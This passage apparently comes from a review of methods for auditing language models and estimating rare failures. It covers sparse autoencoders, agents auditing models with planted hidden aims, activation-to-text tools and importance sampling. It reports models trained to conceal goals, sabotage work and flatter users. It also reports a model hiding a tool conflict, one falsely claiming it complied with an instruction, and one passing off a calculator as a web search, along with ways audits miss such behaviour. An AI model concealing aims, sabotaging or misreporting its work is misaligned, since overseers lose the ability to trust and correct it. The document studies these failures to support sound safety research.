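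Labels for broad ideas in Competency Gaps could be wrong in the same way. One of the weak concepts in the group on intuition is labeled "Intuitive understanding and natural ease of use", but its feature could respond to the word "intuitive" in product descriptions. If so, a low score would be weak evidence of how Llama handles appeals to intuition. Inserting the word into questions that Llama answers correctly would be an easy first check. Concepts for dates or multi-digit numbers are less likely to have this problem because the words and the concept are nearly the same thing.

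The standard tests are a poor guide to choosing an SAE that avoids such problems. Chanin audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the most widely used collection. At some settings, two of them gave lower scores the longer an SAE had trained. When Chanin compared four similar SAEs, only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the differences between them from random variation in training. The measure of label quality gave consistent results when repeated, but Chanin could not check it against a known truth because the artificial data used for that check contains no language.

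### Themes as hypotheses

In response to Paulo and Belrose's results, Bohacek and colleagues say that their method doesn't need different SAEs to find identical concepts. The method is meant to suggest where to look, so it is enough for different SAEs to lead to the same themes. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe SAEs as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of its true features.

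This defence is reasonable, especially for gaps in coverage. Someone who suspects that MMLU has no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis can check with a keyword search, whether or not another SAE would have had the same feature for Cuba. But the defence gives up some of the method's appeal. The method was supposed to improve on ordinary topic labels by making thousands of fine distinctions. If only broad themes such as time or refusal are reliable, an experienced tester might have listed many of them without an SAE.

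Each suspected weakness in the model needs an experiment like the one with names. Competency Gaps flagged more than 8,000 concepts for Llama. Ten runs with each concept and ten without it would require more than 160,000 answers, which is practical for a model of this size. Writing pairs of questions that differ only in the concept is harder. If developers accepted any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, up to about 400 harmless concepts would also appear to be weaknesses. Developers would therefore have to repeat the experiment with new questions for every concept that seemed to fail.

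## Audits of language models from the inside before release

Benchmark questions have known answers, so a weak concept lowers a model's score, but other failures have no benchmark. For example, a model may have learned to give whatever answers scored well in training, even when they don't help the user, and each answer may look fine on its own. Developers look for such problems in alignment audits, which investigate whether a model has aims or habits that nobody intended. To test how well an audit works, researchers plant a flaw in a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the flaw is.

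### A planted aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit the mistakes of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this training for a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

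An auditor who asks the model for an omelette recipe and gets one with chocolate has found one of its 47 habits. Discovering that a single aim lies behind all of them is harder. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams managed this. A team can do such an audit only once, however, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the people with an agent, a language model that plans its own steps and uses tools. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the aim in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when it pooled the findings of many runs.

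SAEs contributed to these audits, but their training data limits what we can conclude. Agents could succeed with an SAE whose training text included the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed when those documents were left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that an SAE trained on such documents may mainly be a complicated way of searching the training data for incriminating passages, and that success in the earlier work depended on access to that data.

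### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A test with one planted aim can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

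An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set let it chat with the model, and all but one included at least one other tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run was a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. This rule is generous because a list of ten common worries would probably include flattery even if the agent had found nothing. The table gives the success rates of several sets over all 56 models.

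| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Shifting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

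In each of the three best tools, a second language model (the helper) writes many varied prompts, the tested model responds to all of them, and the agent reads the results. None of these tools examines the model's internals. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat, partly because the agent hardly used them. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

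Five tools that read or changed the model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the milder method. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the milder method, and after the stricter method they lowered the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

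One clear exception involved models that had learned to express scepticism whenever a user discussed specific AI legislation. The agent noticed this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool had run the model on 50 general questions and listed the strongest features at each token. Features for regulation and for criticism of government stood out, and the agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. However, Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as an example, and text completion with a helper succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

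In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue from the SAE. The planted behaviour was to write a program that contains the expected test results instead of solving the problem. The SAE listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low success rate can therefore mean that the tool found nothing or that the agent didn't know how to use what the tool found. Stronger agents may make better use of the same features.

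The type of training mattered as much as the tool. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models trained with documents and the milder method, presumably because those models had learned the behaviour from plain text. On models trained with conversations and the stricter method, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the first group of models would greatly overestimate it.

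### Comparing features before and after training

The tools in the table examine only the finished model. Developers usually also have the version from before the last round of training, and comparing the two can indicate what the training changed. OpenAI used this comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as wrong health information, may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

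*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes the procedure. An SAE first extracts features from the activations of both versions of the model, and a program ranks the features by how much their activation differs. The researchers then test each of the top features by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, while the model writes its answers. A second language model grades the answers. If adding a feature makes a sound model misbehave, and subtracting it makes the faulty model behave better, the feature is probably related to the fault. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o has about two million features, and steering with all of them would take far too much computation, so the comparison has to come first.

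In this way, OpenAI found what it calls a "misaligned persona" feature among those that grew in GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that several of the features that weakened most after training on bad advice concern the persona of a helpful assistant, and that steering linked them to good behaviour. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) reports similar features in versions of Llama and Qwen, so the result isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

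The weak point is the ranking. Training a model on wrong health information will also change its features for medical vocabulary, and these may have nothing to do with the harmful answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore rank features by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributed to a particular answer. Strictly, we would set a feature to its average level, run the model again and see how much less likely the answer became. The estimate avoids two million extra runs by using the gradient:

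δ*ᵢₜ* = −(*gₜ* · *dᵢ*) × ((*aₜ* − *ā*) · *dᵢ*)

*aₜ* is the model's activation vector at token *t* of the prompt, *ā* is the average activation vector over many prompts, and *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*. The gradient *gₜ* measures how a small change in the activations would change the model's loss on the answer, which is low when the answer is likely. A feature scores high if it is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. The program averages the score over the prompt, then subtracts the average for a good answer to the same prompt.

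The table compares two invented features at a single token.

| | "Medical terms" | "Contempt" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in activation after training | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Activity above average at this token | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient for the bad answer | −0.01 | −0.4 |
| Gradient for the good answer | −0.01 | 0.2 |
| Attribution for the bad answer | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Attribution for the good answer | 0.02 | −0.10 |
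| Difference | 0 | 0.30 |

Medical terms rank first by change in activation, but contempt ranks first by attribution because medical terms help the good answer as much as the bad one. The attribution estimate assumes the gradient stays roughly constant between a feature's actual level and its average, so it can be wrong when the two are far apart.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two faulty models. They used 35 pairs of bad and acceptable answers from a model that had learned to give wrong health information, and 148 pairs from one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, steering changed the model's behaviour with more of the top 100 features by attribution than of the top 100 by activation. The same feature came first for both models. Steering a sound model with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The researchers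 call it the "provocative" feature because the texts that activate it most are heated political arguments.

The link between heated political prose and flattering a user's beliefs is a good example of a learned dimension that cuts across the categories people use, since nobody would have derived it from a list of requirements. But the attribution method starts from examples of the bad answers, so someone must already have noticed the failure. Ranking features by change in activation needs no such examples and could in principle reveal a failure that nobody has seen. However, it needs a version of the model from before the fault appeared, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect it to find fewer relevant features when a model learns many things at once, as it usually does in training before a release.

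### Turning activations into text

A list of features still leaves someone to work out what they mean together. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead trained a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under test. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a text *z* of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor *R*, receives only the text and has to reproduce the vector. Training minimises the average squared error:

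*L* = 𝔼 ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The text takes the place of an SAE's list of features. The reconstructor can learn directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes texts that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of passages and then penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

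They measure an autoencoder's quality by the fraction of variance it explains, 1 − *L* / *V*, where *L* is the average error and *V* is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If *L* is 0.15 and *V* is 0.50, the fraction is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The text can contain false statements even when the reconstruction is good. When the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 described a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such inventions were common, and further training didn't make them less so. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Auditors can find these errors by comparing the text with the passage, but they can't check statements about what the model was planning or suspecting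 this way, and those are the statements they care about most.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used this method before it released Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the texts mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the user brought up vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In each of the conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the texts also kept mentioning the language the model would answer in, and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

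This suggested that the cause might be training examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. Such examples would teach a model to guess a user's native language from small cues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic then found such examples in the training data. A tester would hardly have thought to list the distinction between users who seem to be native English speakers and users who don't. Because the confirmation came from the data, it doesn't depend on whether the texts were accurate.

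In another case, a user asked for a calculation whose answer was 491, and a rigged tool returned 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate analysis with SAE features supported this. It traced the reply mainly to a feature for numbers ending in 91 that was active while the model processed the question. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

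Both investigations started from behaviour that people or automated tests had already noticed. The method could also detect whether the model represented a conversation as a test, which its answers didn't show. This matters for every audit, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model would behave differently elsewhere. For each conversation, the researchers had the autoencoder describe the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and marked the conversation if any description referred to an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, they marked more than 5% of conversations. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it might be in a test.

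The 5% threshold matters because a rule that needs only one text in 50 will produce false alarms. If one text in 1,000 mentioned a test for no good reason, the rule would mark about 5% of all conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). It marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate moved in the expected direction when the researchers changed the relevant activations, and it fell or stayed the same when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. But in a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the texts mentioned an evaluation less often than the model's own answers did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer. The measure is useful for comparing tests, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that it gives the probability that the model suspects a test.

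During the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, the texts showed reasoning about how a grader would judge the model's work, which the model had not written down. In that task, the model had broken an instruction and labelled its answer as if it had complied.

### The planted aim without the training data

Real audits have no list of correct findings to check results against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the 52 invented preferences. They trained an autoencoder and an SAE on general text that contained nothing about the Oxford paper, then gave an agent various combinations of these two tools, chat, and a search of the training data.

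Agents with the autoencoder could find the underlying aim without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the autoencoder's texts for that answer described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) didn't reliably help in any combination. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. An SAE can only show features it has learned, whereas the verbalizer starts as a copy of the tested model and so contains what that model learned about the Oxford paper.

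This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can uncover a hidden aim, but the researchers had help that an auditor of a real model would lack. They trained both tools at a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. An autoencoder trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model often revealed single habits but never their common cause. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't know which layer to choose and would have to train several autoencoders. The researchers also extended their grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which favours tools that supply it. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits the agents found. When the agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, a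 plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long had a more ambitious main goal, which was to understand a network completely by taking it apart into meaningful components and describing how they work together. If that had succeeded, auditors could have gone through a model's components one by one, as developers can go through every token in a vocabulary. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating activations into text is proving tractable.

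Lindsey gives practical reasons for the hurry. Auditors have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Real incidents also need explaining, including attacks by AI systems on people and computer systems, and explaining them often depends on knowing what a model was representing when it acted.

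Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. This fits what the Korean chronicle suggests about single statements. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

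### When an audit finds nothing

After an audit of a model with a planted flaw, the researchers can say whether the auditors were right. After an audit of a real model that finds nothing, either there was nothing to find or the auditors missed it. How much such a result should reassure us depends on how often the audit finds flaws that exist. If *p* is the probability of a flaw before the audit, *r* is the share of flaws that the audit detects, and there are no false alarms, then

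*P*(flaw | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 10%. A clean result lowers the probability only to 8.0% if the detection rate is 22%, the average for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. The probability falls to 4.5% if the detection rate is 58%, the overall rate of the best tool, and to about 0.6% if it is 95%.

Repeating the audit helps less than it would if runs succeeded or failed independently. Anthropic's agent had a success rate of 13% in single runs and 42% when it pooled many runs. If the runs were independent, four would be enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. Either the runs tended to miss the same things, or the agent lost evidence from good runs when it combined them.

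An audit can lose evidence of sabotage when it combines results from many conversations. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's usual audit that examined models' behaviour but not their activations. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations per model, and a researcher had two hours to judge the results. The researcher identified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising single conversations, but it left the sabotage out of its overall reports on the other two saboteurs, whose average scores looked no worse than those of the harmless models. The saboteurs weren't trained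 to hide what they did, so the result is only weak evidence that the audit would catch subtler ones.

Nobody knows *r* for flaws that arise by themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that grew out of months of varied training. Their stricter models also had extra training against admitting the planted behaviour, which may make it harder to find than most real flaws, which don't come with such training. Testing tools on many kinds of planted flaw gives a range for *r*, but the value for real flaws may fall outside it.

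Auditors who read a model's activations also need to find the right input. The SAE tool in *AuditBench* used 50 general questions, and neither it nor any other tool that works on activations helped to find the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Those models behaved normally with everyone else, so general questions may never have activated whatever the models had learned. The successful tool had the model write users' messages, and some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. A rarer trigger would seldom turn up in a random sample of conversations. Auditors improve the odds by choosing prompts that seem likely to cause trouble, but someone again has to guess the kind of trouble in advance.

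## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

After a search ends, a developer still needs to know how likely the undiscovered failures are. An audit that finds nothing gives little guidance, since nobody knows how many flaws it missed. The developer can instead define one kind of failure and estimate its probability directly, even if it has never occurred in a test.

### What random testing can show

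Suppose a language model fails once in a billion uses. A million random tests would produce 0.001 failures on average, so there is a 99.9% chance that the developers see none. If people then use the model ten billion times, about ten failures will occur.

A run of successful tests puts a loose upper bound on the failure rate. If the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

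| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 30 |

To push the last figure below one, developers would have to run more than 30 billion tests, three times the number of uses. Measuring the failure rate takes even more tests. Estimating a rate *p* with a relative standard error of *r* requires about 1/(*p r*²) tests, which is 100 billion for a rate of one in a billion and an error of 10%.

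Some developers now test at large scale by replaying real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. However, the method cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

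### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate much smaller probabilities. They chose an event that is easy to define, which is that the model *M* ranks a particular token *t* first as the next token. For inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *P*, they wanted to know

*p* = Pr[*M*(*x*) = *t*]

The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight simple input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters. The models were small enough to run on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure the true probabilities. The researchers picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then limited each method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many runs, plain sampling has about an even chance of producing the most common of these targets at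 least once, and will almost always estimate the probability of the rarest as zero.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution *Q* that makes the target more common, and then corrects for the change:

*p* = 𝔼*ₓ*∼*Q* [ (*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)) · 1{*M*(*x*) = *t*} ]

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs *t* and 0 otherwise. Suppose inputs consist of three tokens, each drawn evenly from 100 possibilities, and only one sequence makes the model output *t*, so the true probability is one in a million. A tester who has worked out which tokens matter raises the chance of each to 50%, so the sequence now turns up in 12.5% of draws. Each occurrence counts for 0.000001 / 0.125 = 0.000008. With 125 occurrences in 1,000 draws, the estimate is 0.125 × 0.000008 = 0.000001, which matches the true probability.

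The formula is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far too low. If a second sequence of three other tokens also triggers the target, the true probability is two in a million. The tester's *Q* produces that second sequence about once in eight million draws, so 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss it and give half the true value. Importance sampling therefore depends on a search that finds most of the ways to fail.

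Wu and Hilton searched in two ways. Their token-by-token method changes the probability of each token at each position *i*:

*Qᵢ*(token) ∝ *Pᵢ*(token) · exp(*sᵢ*(token) / *T*)

Here *sᵢ* is a gradient-based estimate of how much the token raises the target's score, and *T* controls how strongly the search favours such tokens. If a token has an ordinary probability of 1% and raises the score by 2 more than the alternatives do, setting *T* = 0.5 increases its probability to about 36%. The other method scores whole inputs, with *Q*(*x*) ∝ *P*(*x*) · exp(*Mₜ*(*x*) / *T*), where *Mₜ*(*x*) is the target's score. It finds promising inputs by a random walk that changes tokens step by step. The token-by-token method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because a token's effect in a larger model depends more on the other tokens.

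### Activation extrapolation

The second family of methods runs only ordinary inputs and never has to find one that triggers the target. In the simplest version, a program records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each input. It fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to these differences, and computes the part of the distribution that lies above zero:

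*p* ≈ Φ(μ / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is about one in a billion. If the standard deviation is 2.4, zero is only five above and the estimate is almost 300 times higher. A modest error in the fit, or a tail that isn't normal, can therefore make the estimate badly wrong.

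A better version, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the activations just before the model computes its scores. It rescales them so that their dimensions are uncorrelated, then splits each activation vector into a part *a* along a direction that favours the target and a remainder *b*. It then combines every *a* with every *b*:

*p* ≈ (1/*n*²) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* 1{*aᵢ* + *bⱼ* produces *t*}

This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors. A target may appear among them even if no real input triggered it, since one input may have had an unusually favourable *a* and another an unusually favourable *b*. The method assumes that the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that uncorrelated quantities may still depend on each other, and reports that the method tends to overestimate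 rare events.

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both were more accurate than plain sampling. To measure accuracy, the researchers compared each estimate *p̂* with the true value *p*:

loss = *p*/*p̂* − ln(*p*/*p̂*) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where a false assurance is usually worse than a false alarm. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling returns when its search finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that a developer could not do this in practice, because the true probability is unknown.

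Parulekar and Liu's own method moves step by step through activation space towards the target, without assuming independence. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat quadratic logit decomposition on two of three small transformers of the same sizes. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate.

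Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search for inputs. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular string is practically impossible, but that string's probability is easy to estimate by treating all strings as equally likely. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example closer to AI safety, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester may be unable to write an input that triggers this detection, but the model's internals might still show what it would do. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure without first finding an input on which it fails, as adversarial training requires.

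*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that goes further and runs no inputs at all. It starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes them, along with higher-order statistics that describe departures from a normal distribution. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and a trained network could contain a rare special case that a few summary statistics don't capture.

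### Forecasting from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) worked with much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their method relies on the randomness in how a language model usually chooses its words, which means that a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Each query therefore has an elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Many small probabilities can add up to a high risk. For example, if 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is 63%.

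The method extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*) and assumes that, far enough into the tail, the share of queries above a score falls exponentially. If ψ(*n*) is the score that one query in *n* exceeds, then

log(1/*n*) = *a* ψ(*n*) + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. Along this line, the exponent of the probability is multiplied by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, that factor is two thirds. The worst query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

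For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of harmful answers in general. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

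The assumption about the tail has some support in extreme value theory, which shows that under fairly general conditions the highest values of a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and give reasons for expecting it. But the theory applies to samples large enough to reach the tail, and they acknowledge that a test set may be too small. For example, if one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that reliably triggers a failure and all the others are harmless, there is a 98% chance that 900 test queries contain no such phrase. Their ten highest scores would then give no hint of it, yet the phrase has an 83% chance of appearing at least once in 90,000 queries. The method is better suited to risks that increase gradually from query to query.

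### Larger models

Since 2025, researchers have applied importance sampling to larger models, often by sampling unusual answers instead of unusual inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep a harmful request fixed and steer the model's activations in a direction that makes it more likely to comply. They then weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the steered one. If an answer has a probability of 0.000002 in the original model and 0.01 in the steered one, its weight is 0.0002. They can keep the weights from varying too much by mixing the two models or returning to the original after the first few tokens.

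They tested five models with between one and about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it complied at least once with 74.0%. Importance sampling gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) describes a related method that blends the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version of the same model.

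Harmless-looking changes in wording greatly changed the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but the most effective rewording raised the chance to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond when other users word the same request differently. The researchers also used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were good. Because they split the rewordings at random, most requests probably had versions in both groups, which made the forecast easier.

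*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a program that learns which kinds of ordinary benchmark questions a model tends to get wrong and samples more of them. The program measured error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to measure a 0.01% error rate with the same precision.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search the embedding space of a small second model, so they need no access to the tested model's internals. They draw a random vector of 200 numbers, convert it into 40 points in that space and replace each point with the nearest token. The resulting prompt may not make sense. One event they look for is a runaway answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computation.

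To reach this event, their method splits one very unlikely step into several moderately unlikely ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of answers to 1,000 random prompts had at least 878 tokens. The method then varied the vectors behind those prompts, keeping only changes whose answers stayed above that length, until it had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,719 tokens, and the next round raised the limit to 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

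0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with that many prompts would have found only about one runaway answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 at its highest setting was 1.3%.

It is hard to know how far to trust these estimates when the events are extremely rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an estimator has to be checked against a reliable true value, and that finding this value by plain sampling takes too much computation for the very events of interest. Wu and Hilton could run a tiny transformer four billion times, but nobody can do this with a leading model. Angell and colleagues report one probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², but their check used 10,000 answers per request, far too few to confirm a probability that small. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range in which they compared their method with plain sampling.

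### The need for a known distribution and a defined failure

All these estimates depend on the choice of input distribution. The table shows how the probability of a runaway answer changed when Eshra and colleagues generated the prompts from different embedding spaces.

| Tested model | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from the embeddings of Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
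| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The models were the same in both columns, so Eshra and colleagues present their results as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates to expect in use.

The failure rate in use also depends on who the users are, just as the accuracy of the classifier in Wiesbrock's example depended on the mix of cats and dogs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) therefore recommends that assessors specify the intended use. For a pedestrian detector, this would require a probability distribution over street scenes, including scenes with clothing that nobody thought to list. Past data can substitute for this distribution as long as future use resembles the past. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when future use differs, as it can when attackers change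 their queries in response to a model's answers.

The developer also has to define the failure before estimating its probability. Wu and Hilton used a single token, Eshra and colleagues a length limit, and Angell and colleagues a second model's judgement, which can be wrong. None of these methods would have found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian unless somebody had thought to check for it. OpenAI's replays are a partial exception, because reviewers can search the new answers for misbehaviour that nobody has defined. OpenAI reports that an automated search of this kind would have revealed before release that a model was using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. That behaviour was common enough to appear in the replayed conversations. If a failure is both undefined and rarer than one in 200,000 messages, replaying traffic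 will probably miss it, and the estimation methods can't be used because they need a defined failure.
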